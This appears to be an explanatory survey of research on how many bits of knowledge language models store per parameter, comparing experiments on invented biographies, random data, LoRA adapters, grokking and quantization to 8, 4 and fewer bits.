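Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The largest networks they trained were much smaller, and the prediction assumes that every fact appears often enough in training. It also depends on a guess about the length of the textbooks. They estimated that Wikipedia and the textbooks total 20.5 billion words, so the knowledge fits only if each word contains less than 0.7 bits of it on average.

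### Facts mixed with other text

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of the text that language models train on. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of people drawn from a second, much larger population of 100 million. Most of these people never appeared in the text, so the network had little chance of learning about them. Each biography in the remaining eighth still appeared 100 times, but the network stored only about a twentieth as much information about those people as it had when trained on their biographies alone.

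More training repaired most of the damage. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the loss shrank to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures, 1.5 after 600 and 1.3 after 1,000. Putting the same special symbol at the start of every useful biography worked better, even though nobody told the network what the symbol meant. The loss was then a factor of 2 after 100 exposures and disappeared after 300. In practice, a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page could serve the same purpose.

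Junk text did no harm when it described the same 1,000 people repeatedly. The amount of junk was the same in both cases, so the harm came from junk that kept introducing new people. Stored information fell 20-fold because training failed to use the available capacity, since the number of parameters had not changed.

Real web text can make facts harder to memorize than random junk does, because it contains patterns worth learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. A network with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Above about 30%, it began to memorize them quickly. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

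Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a bag of limited size. Training reduces the total error on all the text, so it favours whatever reduces the error most for the space it takes up. If each person appears rarely enough, a small network reduces the error more by using all its space for other patterns from the web. A larger network trained on the same share of biographies can benefit from learning them, because it has space left after learning the most useful patterns.

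Removing some of the facts helped, as this explanation suggests it would. If the biographies fill the same amount of text but describe fewer people, each person appears more often and becomes worth storing. Rewriting the facts more compactly also helped, because more repetitions fit into the same space.

A thousand exposures were enough to reach 2 bits per parameter when the network had nothing else worth learning, so they may not be enough outside controlled experiments.

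### An earlier estimate from real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues tried a similar experiment with real facts in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), shortly after Allen-Zhu and Li's paper appeared. Most of the facts came from a table of 10 million companies, which listed details such as each company's founding date and legal representative. For networks with up to 500 million parameters, they looked for the largest set of facts that each could recall with at least 95% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

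Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. By extending the trend, they estimated that a network would need a trillion parameters to memorize all of it in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. This count excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The figure can't be converted into bits per parameter because real facts vary in how predictable they are. For example, a company's name may suggest its region, and they found that their networks could sometimes predict the longitude of a company that wasn't in the training data.

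The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It extrapolates a trend in small networks by a factor of thousands, and the same paper found that storage kept improving until about 1,000 passes.

Lu and colleagues also found that networks were bad at saving space on redundant facts. A network that learned both "company A's legal representative is B" and "B is the legal representative of company A" did about as well as one that learned two unrelated sets of facts, so it seemed to store each direction separately. The networks did save space when two details of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

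Later work by Basareh and colleagues suggests that poor training may explain some of this waste. They trained networks on facts with a built-in pattern, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling". When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the two settings that earlier studies had tuned, patterned facts needed as large a network as random ones. After a fuller search of training settings, the patterned facts fitted into smaller networks.

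### Which parameters to count

The number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li included the embedding table, but only the rows for the 3,275 word fragments that appeared in their biographies, so they counted the smallest GPT-2 model as 88 million parameters instead of the usual 124 million. Counting the unused rows too would lower the result from 2 bits per parameter to 1.4. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the network never used them, but a model's advertised size includes them, so multiplying that size by 2 mixes two different counts.

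The choice matters far more in Basareh and colleagues' search for the smallest one-layer networks that could memorize random facts. Each fact links one thing to another through a relation, as in (Paris, capital of, France), but the program chooses the answer at random. The embedding table has one row for each thing and one for each relation, and each row's length is the network's width.

The researchers found that the number of facts a network could store grew exponentially with its width. A width of 9 was enough for 780 facts, and a width of 19 for 49,920. Roughly doubling the width multiplied the number of facts by 64, which makes these networks look far more efficient than Allen-Zhu and Li's.

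The largest case shows where the extra efficiency comes from:

- There are 16,640 things and 3 relations, which make 49,920 facts.
- Each answer is one of 16,640 things and contains log₂ 16,640, or 14.02 bits. The whole dataset contains about 700,000 bits.
- At a width of 19, the attention and feed-forward layers have 12 × 19² + 15 × 19, or 4,617 parameters.
- The embedding table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,217 parameters.

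Dividing 700,000 bits by the 4,617 parameters outside the table gives 152 bits per parameter. Dividing by all 320,834 gives 2.18.

The larger figure can't mean that each of the 4,617 parameters stores 152 bits. Even as 32-bit numbers, they could hold only about 148,000 bits in total, roughly a fifth of the information. At least about four-fifths of it must therefore be in the embedding table.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show how such a network can work. The row for each thing holds a blend of all the answers about it, and the rest of the network picks out the answer that fits the question. To test this, they froze the feed-forward layers of a trained network and gave each thing a new row made from a different set of facts. The network could answer questions about the new facts without further training, so its feed-forward layers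 had learned how to look up answers rather than memorizing them.

This also explains the exponential growth. In the largest case, each thing has three facts worth 14 bits each, so its row of 19 numbers has to hold about 42 bits, or 2.2 bits per number. Doubling the number of things makes each answer one bit longer, so each row has to hold 3 more bits, which takes only one or two more numbers. The table also needs twice as many rows, so the total number of parameters more than doubles while the width grows slowly. The number of bits per parameter hardly changes.

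In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of things and relations. When there were fewer things, the table of facts had fewer rows and the network had to be wider. The following table compares the two ends of that experiment with the largest case. The bits per parameter for the two smaller datasets follow from the widths the researchers reported.

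| | 16,640 things, 3 relations | 9,216 things, 1 relation | 96 things, 96 relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 49,920 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Smallest width | 19 | 6 | 45 |
| Parameters outside the table | 4,617 | 522 | 24,975 |
| Parameters in the table | 316,217 | 55,302 | 8,640 |
| Bits per parameter outside the table | 152 | 233 | 2.4 |
| Bits per parameter, counting all | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Counting every parameter gives a result close to 2 bits per parameter, even when most of the parameters are outside the table. If the table is left out, the result varies by a factor of almost 100 between datasets. The full count is better for comparing storage because training adjusts the numbers in the table too.

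Adding layers had a similar effect. At a width of 8, a one-layer network could memorize about 730 facts and a 16-layer network about 4,850, so 16 times as many layers stored less than 7 times as many facts. But the larger dataset also needed a larger table, and both networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted.

Basareh and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 exposures, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li, and searched extensively for the best training settings. They still found only about 2 bits per parameter, which is good evidence that Allen-Zhu and Li had not stopped training too soon. The test was also stricter, because a network had to recall every fact correctly and got no credit for partial knowledge. But each network had at most a few hundred thousand parameters, and its input was always a thing and a relation, not a sentence.

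### What invented facts leave out

A network can become much better at reasoning without storing more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary networks with looped ones, which pass their signals through the same layers several times before answering. Looping adds computation but no parameters. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on invented biographies.

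Looped networks did much better than ordinary ones on arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, which both had to solve without writing down any steps. An ordinary three-layer network got 11% of the longest problems right, while a network of the same size that went through its three layers four times got 92%. The looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?"

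A network design that stores more facts per parameter can be worse at reasoning. *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested storage separately from several kinds of reasoning. After 100 exposures, networks that compress everything they have read into a running summary stored about 40% more facts per parameter than transformers, but transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long.

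The figure also leaves out most of what a network learns about language. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies use a few hundred sentence templates, which their calculation doesn't count. A model trained on real English has to use some of its parameters for grammar, the meanings of words and many styles of writing. Its capacity for facts could therefore be lower than 2 bits per parameter, even if it stores more information in total.

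Lu and colleagues found direct evidence of this competition. They trained networks to memorize facts while also learning either to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to tell whether a product review is positive. Learning either skill reduced the number of facts the networks could recall. The researchers could count the lost facts but not the bits each skill took up, because that would require drawing the skill at random from a list of all possible skills, and nobody has such a list.

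## Networks trained on random data: from under one to about five bits per parameter

Random data contain no grammar or meaning, so a network trained on them can only memorize them, and any prediction better than chance comes from information it has stored. Measurements with random data still range from about 0.8 to about 5 bits per parameter. The researchers used different networks, training methods and scoring rules, and only some of these differences have a known effect.

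### Random labels in recurrent networks

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, which process their input in steps and use the same parameters at every step. They adapted the perceptron's task. Each network received a random string of binary digits, ran for five steps, and then had to output the binary label randomly assigned to that string. Each label again carried one bit.

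The researchers counted how many labels each network got right. If it gets a fraction p of b labels right, the mutual information between its answers and the true labels is

I = b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A network that gets 99% of 100,000 labels right has stored about 92,000 bits. One that gets 75% right has stored about 19,000, because guessing alone would get 50% right.

A network given too few labels to memorize still has unused capacity at the end of training, while one given too many may do little better than guess. Collins and colleagues therefore used a tuning program to choose the number of labels, along with settings such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. The program trained a network fully, measured how many bits it had stored, and used the result to choose the next settings. It did this more than 1,000 times for each network size, and a single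 run could last up to 20 million training steps.

The best runs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter. The average was about 5, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which researchers could not assume at the time.

The best datasets contained only slightly more labels than the number of bits stored, so the networks must have got nearly every label right, rather than storing a little information about each of many poorly learned labels.

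Two features of the networks affected the result:

- **The neurons' response.** Each neuron converts the sum of its inputs into an output. Most of the best networks could use tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When Collins and colleagues looked only at runs with ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero, the maximum fell to about 3.5 bits per parameter.
- **The number of steps.** Networks that ran for a few more steps before answering stored more, but the gain soon levelled off.

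Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, so the figure of 5 bits per parameter is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that ordinary training can store well over 2 bits in each parameter.

### Memorization as compression

Morris and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work for language models trained on real text. Mutual information is an average over all the datasets a network might have received, but a researcher usually has one dataset and one trained model. They therefore started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string.

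No general procedure can find the shortest description, so a compression method called arithmetic coding served as a stand-in. It uses a model's predictions to encode a sequence, and the code is about as long as the model's total loss on that sequence, measured in bits. Better predictions therefore produce shorter codes.

Random sequences make the calculation simple. In the main experiments, each sequence had 64 tokens (the symbols a language model reads and writes), each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A token therefore contains 11 bits and a sequence 704. If a trained model can encode one of these sequences in 200 bits, it has memorized the other 504. Adding up the memorized bits for every sequence gives the total the model has stored.

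For real text, Morris and colleagues separate memory of a sentence from knowledge of English by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. They define unintended memorization as

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here X is the dataset, Θ is the process that generated it, and Θ̂ is the trained model. The first term is the uncertainty about the data for someone who already knows the general patterns. The second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the trained model. Any other information the model holds about the data counts as generalization.

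Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 150. The trained model has memorized 50 bits of that sentence. If the reference model needs only 120 bits, the trained model has memorized none of the sentence by this measure, because general knowledge of the language is enough to encode it in fewer bits.

The answer for real text therefore depends on the choice of reference model.

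### A plateau at about 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The networks memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of bits they memorized stopped rising. The researchers took the highest total for each network as its capacity.

One network in the results had 8 layers, a width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Its capacity was 25.1 million bits.

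1. Dividing 25.1 million by 6.86 million gives about 3.65 bits per parameter.
2. At 704 bits each, 25.1 million bits is the content of about 35,700 sequences.
3. The parameters occupy about 110 million bits, so the recoverable information fills 23% of the space.
4. Training lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. With a dataset of 35,700 sequences, that makes about 57,000 exposures to each one, compared with 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments.

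Morris and colleagues list results for networks with 16 combinations of depth and width. These networks stored between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter, with an average of 3.51. The usual figure of 3.6 comes from fitting a straight line to capacity against number of parameters, which gives a slope of 3.64.

They also tested whether the result depended on the form of the data. They kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens, then varied the vocabulary size from 128 to 4,096. They predicted that a network would memorize the whole dataset if it had the capacity, and would otherwise store 3.64 bits per parameter. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

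The figure is a lower bound on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best parameters or may stop too early. When training ended for one network on the two largest datasets, the amount stored had reached only about 82% of the plateau with 4 million sequences and 55% with 8 million. A million steps trains the network on each sequence about 512 times in the smaller dataset and 256 times in the larger.

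### What happens when real text fills a network

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web pages, cut into sequences of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. Memorization again rose with the size of the dataset and levelled off near the capacity they had measured with random data. Beyond that point, the total stayed roughly the same as the dataset grew, so the networks stored less about each sequence.

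With still more text, unintended memorization fell as the networks replaced details of particular sequences with patterns that helped them predict many sequences. Their predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached their capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

The change also appeared when the researchers gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and asked for the rest. Networks trained on very small datasets could complete every sequence. Networks trained on large datasets completed training sequences about as often as sequences they had never seen, so they succeeded because the text was predictable rather than because they had memorized it.

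Even then, networks memorized some sequences. In a network with 20 million parameters that had trained on more text than it could hold, 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English dataset. The network could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. A network can therefore memorize a few sequences in full even when it stores little per sequence on average.

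Morris and colleagues suggest that networks begin to generalize because they run out of capacity. A network that can't store each sequence separately has to learn patterns that many sequences share. This explanation fits their results, but later experiments on arithmetic show that limited capacity can't be the only reason.

### How much an adapter can store

Developers often adapt a finished language model by freezing its parameters and training a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and the length of their shorter side is called the rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 1 has 2,000 parameters instead of a million.

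Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same measurement to adapters, again using random sequences of 704 bits. Their main test network had 2.2 million parameters and had already trained on Wikipedia articles. They measured storage after different amounts of further training:

| Parameters that changed | Number | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 64,000 | After 256,000 |
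|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

Tan and colleagues used 32-bit parameters, and their result for the whole network supports Morris and colleagues' average of 3.83 bits per parameter at the same precision. The adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

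Results were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Even the longest runs had not quite levelled off, since doubling the training from 128,000 to 256,000 steps still added 2% to 7%.

The adapter's position mattered too. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 51% more per parameter than one with nearly the same number of parameters on the attention layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter. Part of that larger gap may come from poor training, because the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a feed-forward adapter affects each prediction more directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens.

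Another test shows that something outside the trainable parameters can limit a measurement. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random parameters, and the adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the network's output scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter.

The adapter had enough capacity for the information, but the frozen network's output scores were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. At that probability, predicting a token from a list of 2,048 saves only about half of its 11 bits, however well the adapter has learned the sequence.

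An adapter's capacity is also a poor predictor of how much of it ordinary training will use. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to solve three-digit additions, using 2,000 examples with answers. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples because the underlying model could already do most of the sums.

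### A much lower figure from a grokking experiment

Song and Ye (2026), in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, measured capacity to find out which of their transformers were large enough to memorize the training examples. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only later learns to solve new ones. Their task was modular division, a form of division in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

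To find out, they trained small networks to link random four-symbol inputs to random labels. Each label was one of 115 symbols, so it contained about 6.8 bits. The networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of what Morris and colleagues found.

Several features of the experiment could explain such a low result:

- **Dropout.** At each training step, this technique sets some of the network's internal signals to zero at random, in this case 20% of those in the feed-forward layers. The network can't depend on any one signal, so it has reason to store the same information in several places.
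- **Weight decay.** Each step also shrank every parameter by 0.1%, which gradually erases information unless training keeps restoring it. Tan and colleagues used no weight decay.
- **Size.** The networks had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters.
- **Training length.** Training stopped after 100 passes through the data without a clear improvement, or after 5,000 passes at most. Even the largest dataset allowed no more than 95,000 steps, compared with a million for Morris and colleagues.
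- **Scoring.** A confident wrong answer could cost more than a correct one earned. A network that gave the true label a probability of one in a million lost about 13 bits, nearly as much as it gained from two perfectly learned labels.

Dropout probably matters most. An earlier version of Song and Ye's paper reports a capacity of 2.16 bits per parameter in tests without dropout. Those tests used nearly the same network sizes, and the same dataset sizes, weight decay and stopping rule. Dropout is the only change in training the two versions describe. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the random seeds also changed and the earlier version used only one seed for each combination of network and dataset.

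Weight decay, small size and short training could all contribute to the remaining gap between 2.16 and 3.6 bits per parameter, but Song and Ye did not measure how much any of them affects capacity.

Their timings do show why short training is a problem. They trained networks of different sizes on the same 6,328 random labels and counted the passes through the data each needed to reach 99% accuracy. A network needed 17 passes when the labels filled 4% of its measured capacity, about 800 at 38%, and about 11,000 at 49%. At 56%, the network had still not reached 99% after 30,000 passes. Dropout was active while the researchers measured accuracy, which lengthened these times, but the steep rise suggests that the last part of a network's capacity takes by far the longest to fill.

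The main experiment also bears on Morris and colleagues' idea that networks generalize when they run out of capacity to memorize. In one version of the division task, memorizing the training examples would take about 38,000 bits, or 49,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. A network with about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, still generalized to new examples without any delay in at least one of ten runs.

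Song and Ye argue that a network groks if it can memorize the examples at least as quickly as it can learn the rule. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which the two speeds matched was a good guide to where grokking began, although it was about 50% too high.

### Why the published figures differ

The following table compares these experiments with two that used invented facts.

| Study | What the network had to store | Training | Credit for partial learning | Bits per parameter |
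|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | One binary label per random input | Best of more than 1,000 tuning runs | Based on the share of correct labels | About 5 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Sequences of 64 random tokens | 256,000 steps | Yes, once the code is shorter than 704 bits | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 random tokens | 1 million steps | Yes | About 3.6 |
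| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | Yes | 2 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts without sentences | Up to 40,000 exposures | No | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye, without dropout | One of 115 labels per random input | Up to 5,000 passes | Yes, with losses for confident errors | 2.16 |
| Song and Ye, with dropout | One of 115 labels per random input | Up to 5,000 passes | Yes, with losses for confident errors | 0.785 |

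**Training length** is the best-supported explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100, and Tan and colleagues' whole network stored 30% more after 256,000 steps than after 16,000. But longer training probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues gave their networks up to 40,000 exposures, not far from the 57,000 in the example from Morris and colleagues, and still found only about 2 bits.

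Tuning matters, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to the figure of 5 bits. In the one-layer networks that Collins and colleagues trained, between 12% and 57% of randomly chosen settings made training fail completely on a separate bracket-counting task. Collins and colleagues don't report how much their networks would have stored on the random-label task with typical settings. Basareh and colleagues also searched widely for good settings but didn't get far above 2 bits, so tuning alone doesn't guarantee a high result.

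The design of the recurrent networks may explain part of the difference between 5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Restricting them to the ReLU activation function gave about 3.5 bits, and GPT-2 uses the similar GELU function. The closeness of 3.5 and 3.6 may be a coincidence, since neither group tried tanh in a transformer. Reusing parameters over several steps raised capacity in the recurrent networks but made no difference in the looped transformers trained on invented biographies.

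Counting information from partly learned datasets raises the capacity estimate modestly where the data allow a comparison. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on datasets of several sizes. With 1,600 sequences, it stored 93% of the information, or 1.91 bits per parameter. With 3,200, it stored 54%, or 2.22 bits per parameter. Counting only datasets that the adapter had learned almost completely would have lowered its estimated capacity by 14%.

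Scoring rules can also miss learning. With 6,400 sequences, the same adapter scored zero. Before training, the model needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. Training reduced this to about 840 bits for sequences outside the training set, but a training sequence counted toward the score only if it took fewer than 704 bits, and none did. The zero didn't affect the adapter's reported capacity, which comes from the dataset size with the highest score.

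All the transformer studies in the table count the embedding rows their networks used, so the choice of which parameters to count doesn't explain the differences between the transformers.

Which parameters are counted matters more for adapters. Tan and colleagues divide by the trainable parameters only, which makes sense because the others can't change. Including the frozen parameters would have lowered the figure for their rank-16 adapter from 3.40 bits per parameter to 0.28.

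The kind of data is the most obvious remaining explanation for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, but this is a conjecture. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number and length of their facts, and Morris and colleagues varied the length and vocabulary of their sequences, but each group's result stayed close to its typical value. The need to understand sentences can't be the main reason, because Basareh and colleagues used facts without sentences and still found about 2 bits.

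Random sequences may be easier for a network to retrieve than facts about people. After the first few tokens of a sequence, the network can use any combination of the earlier tokens as a cue for the next, whereas it has to retrieve a person's birth date from the name. To test this, researchers would need to train the same transformer on both kinds of data for equally long and score the results by the same rule.

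## What changes when the bit-width changes

Researchers have measured how much a network stores in different number formats. Above about 8 bits per parameter, the format makes almost no difference, whereas halving the bit-width would halve capacity if the network used every bit to store information. Below about 8 bits, the amount stored depends heavily on whether the network was trained in the smaller format or converted to it afterwards.

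### From 32 bits to 8

Morris and colleagues repeated their random-data experiments with 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones. Average capacity rose by 0.32 bits per parameter, from 3.51 to 3.83, so about 98% of the added space held no recoverable information. All 16 network designs gained capacity, by between 0.04 and 0.64 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained 16-bit networks to 8 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method. The networks kept nearly all their facts, even when they were already storing 2 bits per parameter. In those networks, the share of the available bits needed to store the facts rose from an eighth to a quarter.

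### The entropy of a weight file

Lossless compression is another way to examine what the 16 bits contain. Many language models use the bfloat16 format, which works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, eight store an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and seven store the digits after the point.

The exponents are predictable because most weights in a network are similar in size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the weights of recent language models. In the three models that *ZipServ* (2026) covers, the three most common exponents account for more than two-thirds of the weights, and the exponent's entropy is 2.57 to 2.74 bits instead of 8. The sign and the remaining digits hardly compress. That leaves about 10.6 bits per weight, so a compression program can shrink the file by about a third and still restore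 every weight exactly.

A network can't hold more information than its parameters' entropy, so these measurements lower the upper limit from 16 bits per parameter to about 10.6. They don't show that each parameter stores 10.6 bits of knowledge. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculated the same quantity for random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to bfloat16. Those numbers contain no knowledge, yet they have an entropy of 10.46 bits each.

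Networks start training with random numbers of this kind. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tracked the entropy of the exponents in four networks through their first 1,000 training updates. The entropy stayed fairly stable with two of the four training methods tested. Much of the entropy in a finished file can therefore date from before the network had learned anything.

The definition of mutual information separates the two:

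I(data; weights) = H(weights) − H(weights | data)

The last term is the uncertainty about the weights that remains once the training data is known. It is large because the final weights also depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples. Two training runs can produce models that recall exactly the same facts but have quite different weight files. A compression program has to use bits to record which of these files it received, and those bits carry no information about the facts.

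Similarly, the position of the pointer on the dial with the clumsy setter had 4 bits of entropy, but the event it recorded had only 2. If a network has 10.6 bits of entropy per weight and 3.5 bits of recoverable information, the other 7 or so bits are noise like the setter's errors, plus anything that can't be recovered from the network's outputs.

The 10.6-bit figure also treats each weight separately, so it leaves out any savings from patterns across weights. Bravo and colleagues found few such patterns among neighbouring exponents. Encoding the exponents in groups of four saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent.

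### Why 2 bits may not survive in a 4-bit parameter

When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their networks to 4 bits instead of 8, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. It fell because rounding keeps each weight close to its old value but doesn't necessarily preserve the facts stored in the weights. The counting limit does not explain the drop, since 4-bit parameters could in principle hold 4 bits each.

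Suppose a neuron multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, by the weights 0.34, −0.16 and −0.16, then adds the results. The sum is 0.02, which is positive, so the neuron gives the correct label, +1. A 4-bit format has at most 16 levels, and in this example they are 0.1 apart.

- Rounding each weight to its nearest level gives 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The sum is now −0.1, so the label is wrong.
- The weights 0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 use the same levels and give a sum of 0.1, so the label is right.

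The 4-bit format can store the correct label, but rounding to the nearest level loses it. In a real network, each weight helps to store many facts, so a change that restores one fact may erase another. GPTQ reduces the damage by adjusting the remaining weights to offset rounding errors as it goes. But it still approximates one trained network instead of searching all 4-bit networks for one that stores the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that training might need to account for rounding to produce good 4-bit networks.

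### Memorized text after rounding

Networks can also still recall text memorized from real data at 8 bits, but their recall is worse at 4. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested three Pythia networks, whose training text is public. Some of Pythia's developers have also listed 64-token sequences that each network can reproduce. Sasi gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted a success only if they produced the other 32 exactly.

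Sasi ran this test with weights at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits (the largest network started at 16) and also recorded perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a network predicts text. The table gives the results relative to each network's highest precision. The last column is the perplexity at the highest precision divided by the perplexity at the lower one, on the kind of text the networks trained on.

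| Parameters | Memorized sequences kept at 8 bits | Memorized sequences kept at 4 bits | General prediction kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 96% |

Sasi concludes that rounding destroys memorized text faster than general capability. The same pattern appeared with two other 4-bit formats, one of which Sasi wrote independently of the standard software. This may be because exact recall depends on finely tuned weights, while general prediction depends on many weights together.

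Part of the difference comes from the scoring, though. A network has to get 32 tokens right in a row to pass the memory test, so an extra 1% chance of error at each token would make it fail about 28% of the sequences, which is the share the largest network lost. Perplexity is an average per token, so small errors don't build up this way. The 410-million-parameter network clearly made more than a few isolated errors, because the average length of correct text before its first mistake fell from about 28 tokens to 12.

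Sasi also argues that larger networks keep more of their memorized text. Of the three networks, the largest kept the most, but the middle one kept less than the smallest, so the results don't establish a trend. They also can't be converted into bits per parameter, because the sequences are only a sample of what each network memorized.

### Training with few bits from the start

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion directly. They trained small networks on invented biographies. During training, the networks made predictions with rounded weights, while the training program kept precise copies of the weights so it could make small adjustments. The smallest format allowed three values per weight (negative, zero and positive), or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

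The table shows how many bits the networks, which have about 27 million parameters, stored per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. The two middle columns use different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The standard schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, while the other keeps it high until the last tenth and then lowers it.

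| Bits per weight | Trained at this width, standard schedule | Trained at this width, late lowering | Trained at 16 bits, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.72 | 1.64 | not applicable |
| 8 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.67 to 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0 |

At 4 bits, a network trained with rounding and the better schedule stored at least seven times as much as one rounded after training. The 4-bit format can therefore hold more than the network kept when it was rounded afterwards. GPTQ left only 0.14 bits per parameter here, compared with 0.7 in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so the loss also depends on the network and the details of the rounding.

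A network that scored zero may still have stored some of the facts. Confident wrong answers lower a network's total, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar replaced negative totals with zero, so larger errors elsewhere could have hidden some correct predictions.

Confident errors also explain much of the difference between 0.16 and 0.41 bits per parameter for three-valued weights. With the standard schedule, the measured capacity rose during training and then collapsed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this to the month of birth, which these networks never learned to predict. Guessing all 12 months with equal probability would give a loss of 3.6 bits per person. But the networks grew more confident about wrong months, and in one case the loss reached 13 bits. For 1.12 million people, the extra loss comes to almost 0.4 bits per parameter, more than enough to account for the fall.

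The networks' predictions of other details barely changed. When the researchers removed the month from the biographies, the collapse no longer occurred, and the networks stored 0.37 to 0.39 bits per parameter even with the standard schedule. Therefore, 0.41 is a better estimate of what three-valued weights stored in these experiments. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapsed networks had actually lost.

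### Whether the format was full

At 0.41 bits per parameter, the network stored far less than the limit of 1.58 bits. The actual limit averaged about 1.9 bits, because the table of word fragments at the input and the matching layer at the output, which hold about 13% of the parameters, used 4-bit weights. The network therefore used just over a fifth of its capacity, not counting the scale factor that each group of 64 weights shares.

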